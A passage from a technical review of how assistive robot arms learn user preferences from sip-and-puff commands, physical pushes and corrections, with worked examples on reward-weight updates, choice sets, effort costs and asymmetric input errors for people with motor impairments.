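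Low prediction error doesn't guarantee a working policy. In trials on the xArm7, policies trained on the original staircase demonstrations succeeded at all six tasks with both devices, while those trained on merged motion failed at three. With the peg, the policy trained on merged joystick motion hit the pipe, and the one trained on merged sip-and-puff motion missed the hole.

In pick and place and in pouring, the failures came from the arm's joint limits. The demonstrator had steered the arm through every position on the staircase, so those positions were known to be reachable. The merged path passes through positions that nobody has tried, and the algorithm does not check whether the joints can reach them. Barsoum and colleagues repeated pick and place, stirring and the peg task on a Jaco arm, whose joints can make many full turns, and all the policies succeeded. They did not repeat pouring.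 The evidence supports the claim that merging makes motions shorter and faster, but merging did not enable any robot in these tests to complete a task it had failed without merging.

Merging segments can also create a path that hits an obstacle, because the algorithm checks the distances recorded along the original path, not along the new one. Suppose a glass stands halfway along the diagonal between the cup's starting point and its destination. The man's path around the corner stays about 15 cm from the centre of the glass. If the threshold is 10 cm and the glass is narrow, neither segment is protected, and the merged path runs into the glass.

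### Forced order and chosen order

The man may have gone left first because of that glass. With the sip-and-puff, he had to make the two movements one after the other, but he could choose the order. Going forward first would have taken the cup around the other side of the diagonal. His choice of order was therefore informative, and merging the movements discards that information. Barsoum and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect when a sip-and-puff user wanted the sequence itself, and they leave this to future work.

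Some single-axis movements are worth keeping because the task requires them, as when a peg is lined up with a hole and only has to move along one axis. In *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025) let operators lock an axis during a demonstration, as one of several aids for motions that are hard to make by hand. Adding such aids to existing demonstrations of a simulated peg insertion raised the trained policy's success rate from 37.2% to 53.1%.

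One way to separate the order a task requires from the order forced by limited control is to write down which steps must finish before others can start. *Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (Zhao, Ba and Zhi, 2026) does this for a three-armed robot whose operator could control only two arms at a time. A model that interprets video divides each demonstration into steps and proposes the required order, which one of the authors checks. A scheduler then finds the shortest timetable that respects this order and never gives one arm two steps at once. It changes when each step happens but not the motion within it. On six real tasks, policies trained on the rescheduled data finished faster than policies trained on the raw recordings and succeeded about as often.

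For the cup, such a list could state that the leftward movement must come first. But someone would have to know that, and it is easier to learn from video what a task requires than what a user prefers. Barsoum and colleagues consider it an advantage that their rules need no human labeller. The user is probably the best labeller of their own preferences, though, and could answer a yes-or-no question about the order with one sip or puff.

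### From whole tasks to short corrections

Barsoum and colleagues tested whole demonstrations, in which only the user moved the arm, and much of their method does not transfer directly to corrections. The most obvious obstacle is the one-second minimum. At 5 cm per second, a soft sip that moves the cup back 3 cm lasts 0.6 seconds, so the algorithm would discard it as an accident. It would keep the man's full 10 cm movement, which takes two seconds.

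That correction uses only one mode, so the algorithm has no neighbouring movement to merge it with and leaves it unchanged. The correction may still be incomplete. If he also wanted the cup a little lower but decided that another mode switch was not worth the breath, the algorithm cannot recover that missing movement by rearranging the ones he made.

When a correction uses two modes, the second movement may be a response to the first. For example, a user might move a cup back, notice that it now blocks his view of the television, and lower it. Merging the two movements into a single diagonal makes them look planned from the start. A robot trained on the result could learn that he always wants the cup farther away and lower, when he wanted it lower only because it blocked the television.

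Many corrections happen close to the user's face. If the system leaves movements near obstacles unmerged and counts the face as an obstacle, it will not merge those corrections. That is a safe choice for the motion, but it preserves the staircase of one-dimension movements where the user is most likely to make corrections.

The record of which dimensions the mode allowed is the part that transfers best. In mode 1, the man's sip contains no sideways movement because the device could not produce any. A learner with that record could treat the sideways direction as unknown, but a learner without it would take the lack of sideways movement as evidence that he was content with the cup's sideways position.

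### Choosing the mode that reveals the most

Designers can also change the interface before the user acts, instead of repairing the data afterwards. In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021), the system learns from examples of a task how to turn each joystick push into a movement of the whole arm. According to Barsoum and colleagues, such methods usually rely on hand-guided demonstrations from people without impairments, and even the most limited interfaces in that work provide two simultaneous signals, one more than a sip-and-puff device.

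In *Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation* (2017), Deepak Gopinath and Brenna Argall kept the ordinary modes but let the robot choose among them. Suppose the robot knows that the cup belongs in one of two places, both 40 cm forward, with one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right. In mode 1, the man moves the cup forward in either case, so the robot can't tell from his breath which place he wants. In mode 2, his first breath moves the cup left or right. If the device registers one breath in ten as its opposite, the robot's confidence in the side it registered rises from 50% to 90%. Gopinath and Argall call the aim inverse legibility, because the robot makes the human's commands easy to interpret.

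Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, turned this into a score for each dimension k. The software simulates a short movement each way along k, works out how the probabilities of the possible goals would change, and calculates

D_k = w · (Γ · Λ · Ω) + (1 − w) · Υ

where Γ is the highest goal probability after the movement, Λ is the sum of the differences between all pairs of goals, and Ω is the gap between the two most likely goals. Υ measures how quickly the probabilities would separate if the movement continued, and w, which they set to 0.5, balances the short term against the long term. The software adds the scores for both directions, then for all the dimensions in a mode, and selects the mode with the highest total.

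Eight people used a real arm to reach for objects and to pour from a cup, using a joystick and a head array. The paper does not describe any of them as having a motor impairment, and it lists a study with motor-impaired users as future work. Participants could ask the robot to choose a mode at any time. With the head array, this significantly reduced button presses. With the joystick, the presses needed to ask for help cancelled out the reduction in mode switches. Completion times did not differ significantly on either device. Participants succeeded in 92.5% of trials with the feature and 97.9% without it.

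Most participants preferred having the feature, but only four of the eight found it user-friendly. Each request took 2 to 2.5 seconds to compute. Participants often asked the robot to choose a mode and then switched out of it without moving the arm, perhaps because they did not see why the robot had chosen it. The mode that gives the robot the most information may not be the one the user needs next.

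*Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control* (Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, 2022) describes a later version in which the robot can change its position as well as the mode. It replaces the four-part score with mutual information, which measures how much a breath is expected to reduce uncertainty about the goal, and subtracts a penalty for moving far from the likely goals. The calculation includes the user's personal belief and distortion models, so it accounts for misread breaths. In the two-place example, a breath in mode 2 provides 0.53 of the one bit needed if the error rate is 10%, but only 0.12 if it is 30%, so even the best mode reveals little per breath when a user's breath is very unsteady.

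Nine people tested this version by steering a simulated point with a sip-and-puff device, taking turns with the robot. In the comparison condition, the robot used its turn to move towards the goal it calculated to be most likely. Choosing informative positions and modes instead led to fewer mode switches and shorter trials. Success rates in the two conditions were 93% and 90%. Participants thought the robot identified their goal faster when it chose informative positions and modes, but they rated the comparison condition as better at helping them reach the goal.

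Both systems choose among goals that the robot already knows, such as objects on a table. A correction often concerns something else, such as how far the cup should stop from the face. The robot would need a list of possible preferences before it could look for the mode that distinguishes them. In the 2022 design, the user also cannot interrupt the robot during its turn. If the robot moved the cup towards the man's face to find out what he wanted, he could not object until it had finished.

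## Learning a preference from a push on the arm

People who can still move an arm can correct a robot without an interface, by pushing it. A push can point in any direction, so it isn't limited by control modes as a straw or a joystick is. Many robots already use impedance control, which makes the robot arm behave like a spring around its planned path, so it yields to a push and returns to the same path when the person lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued that the robot should change its plan instead, because people usually push when the robot is doing something wrong. They treated the push as evidence about the objective and derived an update that later work has extended.

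The man with the cup cannot push anything, so this example uses a woman who has some movement in one arm. Her robot carries her cup from a shelf on her left to a table on her right. The cup passes 20 cm in front of her face, and she would like it to stay farther away.

### How a push changes the weights

The robot plans the path with the highest reward, θ · Φ(ξ). Here ξ is the path, Φ(ξ) lists how much of each feature the path contains, and θ lists the weight of each feature. The robot has the features but not the weights the person would choose.

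It first estimates the path the person would have preferred. A push acts at one point, and the robot spreads its effect to the points around it:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μ · A⁻¹ · U_H

The planned path is ξ_R and the bent path is ξ_H. U_H contains the force of the push at the current moment and zero at all others, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A links each point to its neighbours, so the path curves instead of jumping at a single point, while its start and end stay fixed. Bajcsy and colleagues built A from accelerations, while *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the fullest account of the method, uses velocities. With velocities and three points between the start and end, a push at the middle point moves the points on either side half as far as the middle one.

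The robot then applies the Boltzmann-rational model to paths and subtracts a penalty for effort:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp(θ · ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²), where ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)

The exact formula would compare ξ_H with every path the person might have wanted, which takes too long during a movement, so the approximation compares it only with the planned path. The number λ represents the cost of pushing. The robot also assumes that the true weights are probably close to its current ones, θ_old, and α sets how far it will let them move. Taking logarithms, it looks for the θ that maximises

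θ · ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖² − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α

The effort term does not contain θ, so it has no influence on the answer. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives the update:

θ_new = θ_old + α · ΔΦ

Each weight shifts in proportion to the change in its feature. The robot plans a new path with the new weights and repeats the process at every time step while the person pushes. If nobody pushes, ΔΦ is zero and the weights stay the same.

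In a simple simulation, the shortcuts only slightly increased regret, the reward lost compared with the ideal path. Losey and colleagues measured a regret of 0.62 for the fast update and 0.55 for a slower calculation that tracked the probability of each possible weight. A robot that kept the bent path but learned no weights needed more corrections than one using the fast update, because each push fixed only the nearby stretch of path.

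The method cannot learn every preference. Because the ends of the path stay fixed, a push does not change where the cup stops, which is what the man with the straw wanted to change. Losey and colleagues write that preferences about timing, such as a slower approach, would need a different way of estimating the intended path. Bajcsy and colleagues do not settle when the robot should apply the new weights to another task.

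### One update by hand

Suppose the robot tracks the cup's distance from the woman's face and its height above the table. It averages each over the three middle points of the path and divides by 40 cm, so both features run from 0 to 1. A fixed penalty on path length discourages detours.

The planned path runs 20 cm from her face and 30 cm above the table. She pushes at the middle point, and the robot bends that point 9 cm away from her face. Her arm sinks as she extends it, so the point also drops 3 cm. The neighbouring points move half as far, which leaves the path 26 cm from her face and 28 cm above the table on average. With α = 2, the update is:

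| Feature | Planned path | Bent path | Difference | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from face | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.15 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.5 |
| Height above table | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 − 2 × 0.05 = −0.1 |

The robot now gives more weight to distance, as she wanted. It has also learned to prefer carrying the cup low, which she did not intend, and this preference grows with every further time step in which her arm sags.

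### Updating one feature at a time

The same research group addressed such side effects in 2018. Real users' corrections do not isolate what they want to change, according to the abstract reprinted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), so the researchers assumed that a person means to correct only one feature at any moment. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, distance changed by 0.15 and height by 0.05, so the distance weight still rises to 0.5 but the height weight stays at 0. The robot chooses again at each time step, so the woman can correct height later.

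The choice depends on how the designer scales the features. If 10 cm of height counted as much as 40 cm of distance, the average drop of 2 cm would count as 0.20, and the robot would conclude that she had meant to lower the cup.

Losey and colleagues compared the two rules in a simulation where a person wanted the cup carried closer to the table and had no preference about its distance from her body. When her pushes were perfect, the rules gave identical results. The researchers then added noise to her pushes and a bias towards pulling the cup to herself. She had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated all features at once and 3.56 when it updated one at a time, a reduction of 32%. When the robot updated all features, it wrongly inferred early on that she wanted the cup near her, and she had to undo that with later pushes.

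### What happened with real people

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the original update with ten people from the Berkeley community, aged 18 to 34 and all with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed JACO2 arm carried a cup in three tasks. Participants had to get the arm to keep the cup upright in one task, carry it lower in another and avoid a laptop in the third. Each task had only one weight to learn, so the two update rules were equivalent. Participants tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that used only impedance control.

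With the learning robot, participants used significantly less force, spent less time pushing and got a motion closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.10, against 1.70 for the other robot. They did not find the learning robot easier to predict. The researchers had chosen the desired motion and shown it to participants beforehand, so the experiment tested whether the robot could recover a known objective, not whether it could learn someone's own preference.

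In a second experiment, twelve people aged 18 to 30, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, tried both update rules. The robot carried the cup too high in one task, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Losey and colleagues measured how close the learned weights came to the correct ones, how often a weight moved the wrong way, and how long and how hard people pushed.

Updating one feature at a time caused fewer changes in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. When both features were wrong, it also produced more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it protected the cup's angle better but learned the height less accurately. A likely reason is that some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the rule discarded the lowering.

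The rules did not differ significantly in pushing time or force, so the experiment with real people gives no evidence for the simulation's prediction that updating one feature at a time would save the user work. Saving work is the benefit that would matter most to someone who tires easily.

### Several pushes with one purpose

Some corrections make sense only together. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carried a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. A person could push only one arm at a time, so the first push squeezed or stretched the bag until they pushed the other arm to match. A robot that interprets each push separately would wrongly infer from the first one that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

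Their method scores the whole sequence of K pushes:

D = Σ δ^(K−t) · R(ξ_t) − γ · Σ ‖a_t‖²

R(ξ_t) is the reward of the bent path after push t, δ reduces the influence of earlier pushes, a_t is the force and γ is the penalty for effort. For each candidate objective, the robot compares this score, D, with D*, the best score any sequence of K pushes could have achieved. The closer D comes to D*, the more likely the objective. Finding D* is slow, so the software calculates it in advance by sampling possible times for the pushes and optimising their forces.

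Nine people each made five sets of corrections on two real arms, and the robot had to identify which of three objectives they had been assigned. It was right 82.22% of the time when it used the sequence of corrections, 53.33% when it used only the final path, and 31.11% when it treated each push as independent. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Another 15 people steered simulated robots in a web browser. With a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence, because people could correct the motion almost completely.

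The task limited these participants to one arm at a time, but an impairment could impose a similar limit. If the woman can't push the cup away without letting it rise, she has to press it down afterwards, because she never wanted it higher. The method can connect the two pushes if she makes both, but if she is too tired for the second, the robot has only the first push to learn from, which moved the cup both away and up.

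### Weak, spastic and one-directional movement

No participant in these experiments was reported to have a motor impairment. For people whose arms are weak, spastic (prone to involuntary contractions) or able to push in only one direction, we have to infer the effects of the update from its equations.

Neither Bajcsy and colleagues nor Losey and colleagues give a minimum force for learning, and in their equations any force above zero changes the weights. One participant said that pushing "hard enough" sometimes seemed to put the robot into another mode. That could indicate a threshold, but it could also happen if the weights shifted gradually until the planner found a different path. Force sensors on a real arm are noisy, so a designer will probably want a threshold. If it were 5 newtons, and the woman could push with only 4 while a spasm produced 15, the robot would ignore her deliberate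 pushes and learn from her spasms.

The problem would remain without the threshold, because the path bends in proportion to the force. If the woman had a quarter of the strength assumed in the worked example, her push would raise the distance weight by 0.075 instead of 0.3, and she would need four pushes to get the same result. Each push also has to work against the arm's springiness, which Losey and colleagues keep so that people can feel where the robot plans to go. A larger μ would compensate for her weakness but magnify her spasms just as much.

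A small push can mean a mild preference or little strength, and force alone cannot distinguish them. Information about effort could, but the basic update drops the effort term. Li and colleagues' comparison with the best possible correction brings it back. Suppose each centimetre of extra distance is worth θ to the woman, and moving the cup d centimetres costs her γd² in effort. The value of θ that best explains her push is then

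θ = 2γd

If pushing takes her four times as much effort as it takes someone else, her 2 cm push indicates as strong a preference as the other person's 8 cm push. The robot can measure d, but it needs a separate estimate of γ for each user, and probably for each direction of movement. It could ask her to push the arm a set distance each way and rate the effort, though prompted pushes may differ from her everyday ones, as prompted breaths did for sip-and-puff users.

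Updating one feature at a time can also make the robot learn less from some users. The rule relies on the unintended part of a push being smaller than the intended part. If the woman's arm sinks so much that the path bends 3 cm away from her face and 9 cm down, the height feature changes most. The robot then lowers the height weight to −0.3 and learns nothing about distance. Updating all features would make the same mistake about height, but would at least raise the distance weight from 0.2 to 0.3.

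A user who can push the arm away but not pull it back can teach the robot to keep the cup farther from her, but if it overcorrects, she cannot teach it to bring the cup closer. Participants in the second experiment could undo mistakes by pushing the other way. She would need another input, such as a button that cancels the last update.

The arm also learns less from each push by someone who can reach it only as it nears the table. With three middle points, a push at the last one bends the path only 75% as much in total as an equally strong push at the central one, because the end of the path is fixed.

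### Learning from the direction alone

A robot can avoid penalising weakness by ignoring the size of the push. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, assume only that a correction points in a direction that improves the motion. They were concerned with people who push too far, because the range of helpful push sizes shrinks as the robot approaches the desired motion, and a large push overshoots. Half of all possible corrections satisfy their looser assumption.

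Each correction then rules out some of the possible weights. The woman's original push raised the distance feature by 0.15 and lowered the height feature by 0.05. Leaving path length aside, this was an improvement only if 0.15 times the distance weight exceeds 0.05 times the height weight. The robot can therefore exclude any objective in which height has more than three times the weight of distance. A push with a quarter of the force would divide both numbers by four and exclude the same objectives.

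However, the method depends more heavily on the direction of each correction. Jin and colleagues allow for noise by averaging several corrections, which works if the errors point different ways. If the user's arm sinks on every push, averaging cannot remove the error, and the robot may rule out the user's actual objective. They tested the method in numerical examples, a user study with two human-robot games and an experiment with a quadrotor drone. It succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections than earlier methods.

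Two recent papers also avoid treating a person's correction as the ideal motion. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) assume only that the corrected path is better than the rest of the planned one. This assumption suits a user who stops halfway because she is tired. Their data were 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a Kinova arm as it moved objects. Comparing the two paths at 30 matched points identified the intended goal with much less error than comparing their averages (a KL divergence of 0.073 against 0.703). They have not yet used the learned values to control a robot. They also study the moments before a correction as a separate source of evidence.

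*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses corrections to decide which combinations of joint movements the robot should explore. The robot then practises within that range and learns from a reward for completing the task. Because it does not copy the person's movements, a clumsy correction need not make the learned policy clumsy. But if a user can push in only one direction, her corrections might define too narrow a range. A reward for completing the task also would not reflect how close to her face she likes the cup.

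### Moving the objects instead of the robot

The updates based on weighted features work only if the designer has listed the right features. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey instead learn a reward model without assuming which tasks the person wants to teach. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) handles pushes that fit no known feature by checking whether an easier push would have had the same effect. This test assumes that the person could have made the easier push.

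A push on the arm can be ambiguous even with the right features. Dragging the arm away from a laptop may also take it away from a cup beside the laptop, lengthen its path and change its posture. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose that the robot instead replay the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. If moving the laptop solves the problem, the robot's speed, posture and path cannot explain the correction, because they have not changed. Scene edits can also express preferences about how objects relate to one another, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop.

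The method learns a new feature from traces, sequences that run from a bad arrangement to a good one. Ngui and colleagues recorded them in extended reality, where a user can move virtual objects and change their properties, for example by filling an empty cup. Their simplest model describes each object by its properties and its position relative to the robot's hand. Moving the laptop 10 cm left therefore changes its relative position in the same way as moving the hand 10 cm right, but doesn't change the relative positions of the other objects.

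In one test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. None of the models learned that only the laptop mattered when they were trained on traces in which the robot moved. When the laptop moved instead, the simplest model learned a feature close to the correct one, but two models that had to learn the relations between objects marked too wide an area as undesirable. Those two did better in another test, where the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup, even though the robot moved in those traces. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have yet to run a user study.

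For someone with limited movement, the fixed motion may be the most useful part of the idea. The robot waits for the edit, so the user can take as long as necessary to find the right control mode, and a virtual object doesn't resist a weak arm. Moving the object with a sip-and-puff device would still require a separate mode for each direction. It is also unclear how to edit a scene that includes the user. To show that the cup passes too close to her face, the woman would have to move a virtual copy of her head.

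## Teacher models for people who cannot make every correction

Suppose the man with the cup wants it 15 cm from his face but runs out of breath when it reaches 10 cm. To learn from this correction, the robot needs a teacher model, an assumption about how a person's wishes lead to their actions. The usual one, the Boltzmann-rational model, compares his correction with the others he could have made. If the robot assumes he could have gone on to 15 cm, it will conclude that he chose to stop at 10 cm.

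Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) argue in *I Know What You Meant* that most robots that learn from demonstrations wrongly treat every motion the arm can perform as one the person could have shown. They studied whole demonstrations, but the reasoning also applies to corrections.

### The alternatives in the denominator

The denominator of the Boltzmann-rational formula sums over the choice set, which contains every correction that the robot's model treats as available to the person. If the set includes a correction the person could not reach, the formula treats the correction they did make as a rejection of that option.

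Let the cup have three possible stopping distances, 5, 10 and 15 cm, and let the robot start out equally unsure which of them the man likes best. His favourite has a reward of 1, and the reward falls by 0.5 for every 5 cm away from it. With β = 5, a correction to 10 cm has these effects:

| Choice set the robot assumes | Belief that he prefers 5 cm | Belief that he prefers 10 cm | Belief that he prefers 15 cm |
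|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 and 15 cm | 7.5% | 85% | 7.5% |
| 5 and 10 cm | 4% | 48% | 48% |
| 10 cm only | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The middle row is right for this man. His correction shows that he doesn't want the cup at 5 cm, but not whether he would prefer 10 or 15. A robot that assumes he could choose any of the three distances concludes that he wants 10 cm, and is over 99% sure of it if he makes the same correction on three mornings. A robot that assumes he had only one option learns nothing, since he would have taken that option whatever he wanted.

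Jonnavittula and Losey prove general results about both mistakes, assuming the person always picks the best motion available to them. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates the set of motions the person can make becomes certain of the wrong objective, while one that underestimates it learns nothing. Underestimating never rules out the true objective, because a motion that is better than everything else the person can do is also better than any smaller group of those alternatives. In their example, an unskilled user wants to carry coffee upright but can't avoid spilling at least 75% of it. A robot that compares the user's motion with every possible motion, including those that spill nothing, infers that the user wanted to spill.

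The proof assumes perfect choices, which a sip-and-puff user cannot make. It also assumes that the robot's error goes in only one direction, but a designer could easily leave out some options the user has and include others he lacks. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies the ways a choice set can be wrong and finds that they affect the inferred reward differently, with some neither helping nor harming on average.

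Underestimating a user's ability can also cause problems. If a man with more breath could have reached 15 cm but stopped at 10 cm because he liked it there, the first row of the table is correct. A robot that used the second row would stay needlessly uncertain about his preference, and he might have to correct it again.

When a user switches between control modes, the robot can work out part of the choice set from the record of which mode was active. In mode 1, every available correction leaves the cup's sideways position unchanged. The reward s that the user gives that position therefore multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, exp(β · s). The factor cancels, so the robot correctly learns nothing about s.

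### Estimating what a person can do

No such record exists for breath and strength. People who are trying to teach a robot rarely show it bad motions, so the robot is unlikely to learn a user's limits by waiting to see bad motions as well as good ones. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person can show only two kinds of motion and has a β of 5, the chance that 50 demonstrations include the worse kind is at most 29%.

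Their software instead generates alternatives that are similar to the user's motion or simpler than it. It assumes that anyone who managed the motion could have managed these too. Some alternatives add small random slips to the user's path, some need fewer inputs, and some hold the inputs steadier. To find a path that needs fewer inputs, the software looks for the inputs U that minimise

‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ · ‖U‖₁²

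where ξ is the user's path, g(U) is the path that the inputs would produce, and λ sets how much simplicity counts against similarity. For the man's correction, one such alternative is a shorter sip that leaves the cup at 8 cm. Compared with that, 10 cm looks like an attempt to get the cup farther away, and the robot can infer a wish for more distance than he managed.

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the method on simulated users in four simple environments. One user could see only a short way ahead, two could change their input only at intervals, and one had to steer three cars but could control only one at a time. The method used these users' flawed demonstrations to infer what they wanted. The standard learner, which assumed that users could demonstrate anything, was overconfident.

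Ten students at Virginia Tech, with an average age of 22, then used a two-axis joystick to teach a seven-jointed arm three tasks, giving three to five demonstrations of each. The researchers had made each task impossible to demonstrate properly. In one, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle, but participants could control only its position. In another, random noise disturbed the arm while they stacked a marker. In the third, moving the cup across the table also tilted it.

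The standard learner reproduced what the participants had managed to do. A second learner, which compared their demonstrations only with noisy versions of those demonstrations, did better but still fell short of what the participants wanted. The full method came closest to the true weights and lost the least reward, and participants rated it significantly higher than the other two.

The researchers imposed the same limits on everyone in this study, and the paper reports no motor impairments among the students. The tasks also favoured the method because the desired motion was always out of reach, so assuming that people wanted more than they showed could only help. A fair test of the method's drawbacks would include a task that participants could perform exactly as they wished. Designers must also tune the method's settings, possibly for each new environment.

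*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* still uses the older assumption. It treats a demonstration from a person with a very high β as preferred to any alternative path, whether or not the person could have produced that alternative.

### Effort and missing corrections

A choice set either includes an option or excludes it, but most physical limits are gradual. The man could make one more mode switch, at a price in breath. The model can include that price by subtracting an effort cost e from the reward of each option:

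P(c) = exp(β · (r(c) − e(c))) / Σ exp(β · (r(c′) − e(c′)))

An option with infinite cost has zero probability, so a correction outside the choice set is the extreme case of a costly one. Jonnavittula and Losey use effort to generate simpler alternatives but leave it out of the formula. Effort did not affect Bajcsy and colleagues' update for pushes, but it changes what the robot learns when the formula includes the full sum over alternatives.

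The effect is largest when the user does nothing, which is always an option and takes no effort. Suppose moving the cup away is worth +1 to the man if he wants it farther away and −1 if he is content. The robot initially assigns these two possibilities equal probability and uses β = 3.

| Effort cost of the correction | If he does nothing: belief that he is content | If he corrects: belief that he wants it farther away |
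|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 67% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 51% | 99.7% |

The absence of a correction is as informative as a correction when correcting the robot takes no effort, but it provides almost no information when the effort is twice what the change is worth to the user. A robot that ignores effort would count every delivery without a correction as approval, and it would be most wrong about the preferences of users who find corrections hardest to make.

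The last column shows that a correction made at great effort is strong evidence, but only if the user meant to make it. A spasm or a misread breath takes no deliberate effort, and the formula doesn't account for either, so the robot also needs a model of device errors before it can rely on a figure like 99.7%.

Effort affects small corrections in a similar way. With a sip-and-puff device, the effort has a fixed part, the hard sips that reach the right mode, and a running part, the breath that keeps the cup moving. The fixed part can explain why he made no correction, and the running part why he made a short one. Once the cup is at 10 cm, the only effort that matters is the next second of breath. If he wants the cup at 15 cm, the last 5 cm are worth 0.5 to him, and if the effort of that second also counts as 0.5, he is as likely to stop as to go on. Suppose the robot is undecided between 10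 and 15 cm and uses β = 5. When he stops, its belief that he prefers 10 cm should rise to 67%. If it ignored effort, the belief would rise to 92%.

The effort these corrections take differs from person to person. As with pushes, the robot needs a separate estimate of it, and counting mode switches is a poor way to measure it for people with spinal cord injury.

### Errors that lean one way

Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a person choosing between two options is equally accurate whichever one they want. Real users can make more errors when they want one option than when they want the other, for example because a muscle is weaker on one side or one switch of a head array is harder to reach.

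Suppose a user wants the cup farther to the right. The device registers left 60% of the time when this user intends right, and right 10% of the time when they intend left. They make ten corrections, which the device registers as six lefts and four rights.

A learner that assumes 80% accuracy in both directions calculates the odds in favour of left:

(0.8 / 0.2)⁶ × (0.2 / 0.8)⁴ = 4² = 16

A learner that knows the actual error rates calculates the odds in favour of right:

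(0.6 / 0.9)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.1)⁴ = 0.088 × 256 ≈ 22

From the same data, the first learner calculates odds of 16 to 1 for left, and the second calculates odds of about 22 to 1 for right. The second learner treats each registered left as weak evidence, only 1.5 to 1 for left, because this user often produces one when they want right. It treats each registered right as 4 to 1 evidence for right, because someone who wanted left would rarely produce it.

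More data makes the first learner worse. After 50 corrections in the same proportions, it would favour left by about a million to one.

Fitting β to the user makes the learner less confident in the wrong answer but does not change that answer. If the difference in reward is 1, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a β of 1.39. Suppose the learner instead measures this user's accuracy over equal numbers of intended lefts and rights. The result is 65%, the average of 90% and 40%, which corresponds to a β of 0.62. The learner then still favours left, by 3.4 to 1, as it would with any positive β, because most of the corrections registered as left. It needs a separate error rate for each direction, as in the distortion models for sip-and-puff users.

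### One rationality coefficient for each user

A personal β is still useful when errors are closer to random, and a robot can fit it from less data than a full table of error rates would need. *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018) used β to infer which of several objects a person was reaching for. The software compares the direction of the user's command with the direction the robot's own planner would take towards each object. The closer the match, the more likely the object, and β sets how sharply the probability falls as the two directions diverge. At first, Jain and Argall used a single value, 0.045 on their own reward scale, fitted to data from a pilot experiment.

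*Probabilistic Human Intent Recognition for Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2019) developed the approach further. Jain's doctoral dissertation, *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (2019), reports a version with a separate β for each user. Participants first steered the arm to known goals in a training task. The software then chose the β that gave the lowest log-loss on that data. Log-loss penalises wrong predictions more heavily the more confident they are.

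The experiment included 24 people without motor impairments and six people with such impairments: four with spinal cord injury, one with muscular dystrophy and one with cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a three-axis joystick, and the other half used a sip-and-puff device. They used a six-jointed MICO arm to fetch, pour and place objects, sometimes changing their goal on the way.

Predictions using a person's own β had significantly lower log-loss than predictions using other people's values. The fitted values were higher for joystick users than for sip-and-puff users, which Jain takes as a sign that the joystick allowed more rational actions. But each person used only one device, so the comparison is also between different people.

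The evidence is weaker for the people the method is meant to help. When the joystick users with motor impairments kept to one goal, a predictor that used their commands did no better than one that used only the hand's distance from each object. Jain suggests that limited finger movement or tremor made their signals noisier. With only three people in that group, the result could also reflect one person's difficulties. Assistance based on either predictor shortened the tasks and reduced mode switches in both groups, so a robot can help even when the user's commands add little to its predictions.

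In these experiments, β helped the robot infer the goal of the task in progress. Nobody tested whether a personal β improves the lasting updates the robot makes from corrections.

### Mistaken beliefs about the robot

People also make systematic errors because they misunderstand how the machine responds. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that a person acts nearly optimally for the machine they think they are controlling. The robot should therefore judge an action by the result the person expected.

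Suppose a technician has halved the arm's speed to 2.5 cm per second without telling the man. He sips for two seconds to move the cup from 5 to 15 cm, but it stops at 10. A robot that assumes he wanted this result learns 10 cm, instead of the 15 cm it would learn by accounting for the speed he expected. He can sip again if he notices the shortfall, so the mistake matters most when the arm blocks his view or he has no breath left.

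Reddy and colleagues learn these beliefs from tasks whose goals are known. The software searches for beliefs about the machine that would make sense of the person's actions, then uses them to infer goals in new tasks. A single known task is not enough, because the software could explain any action by assuming the person expected every action to lead straight to the goal. With several tasks, one set of beliefs has to explain the person's actions in all of them. The researchers also tried limiting the expected results to those that some real action could produce. With this limit, the software in effect models which action the person meant to take when they chose a different one, much like the belief model for sip-and-puff users.

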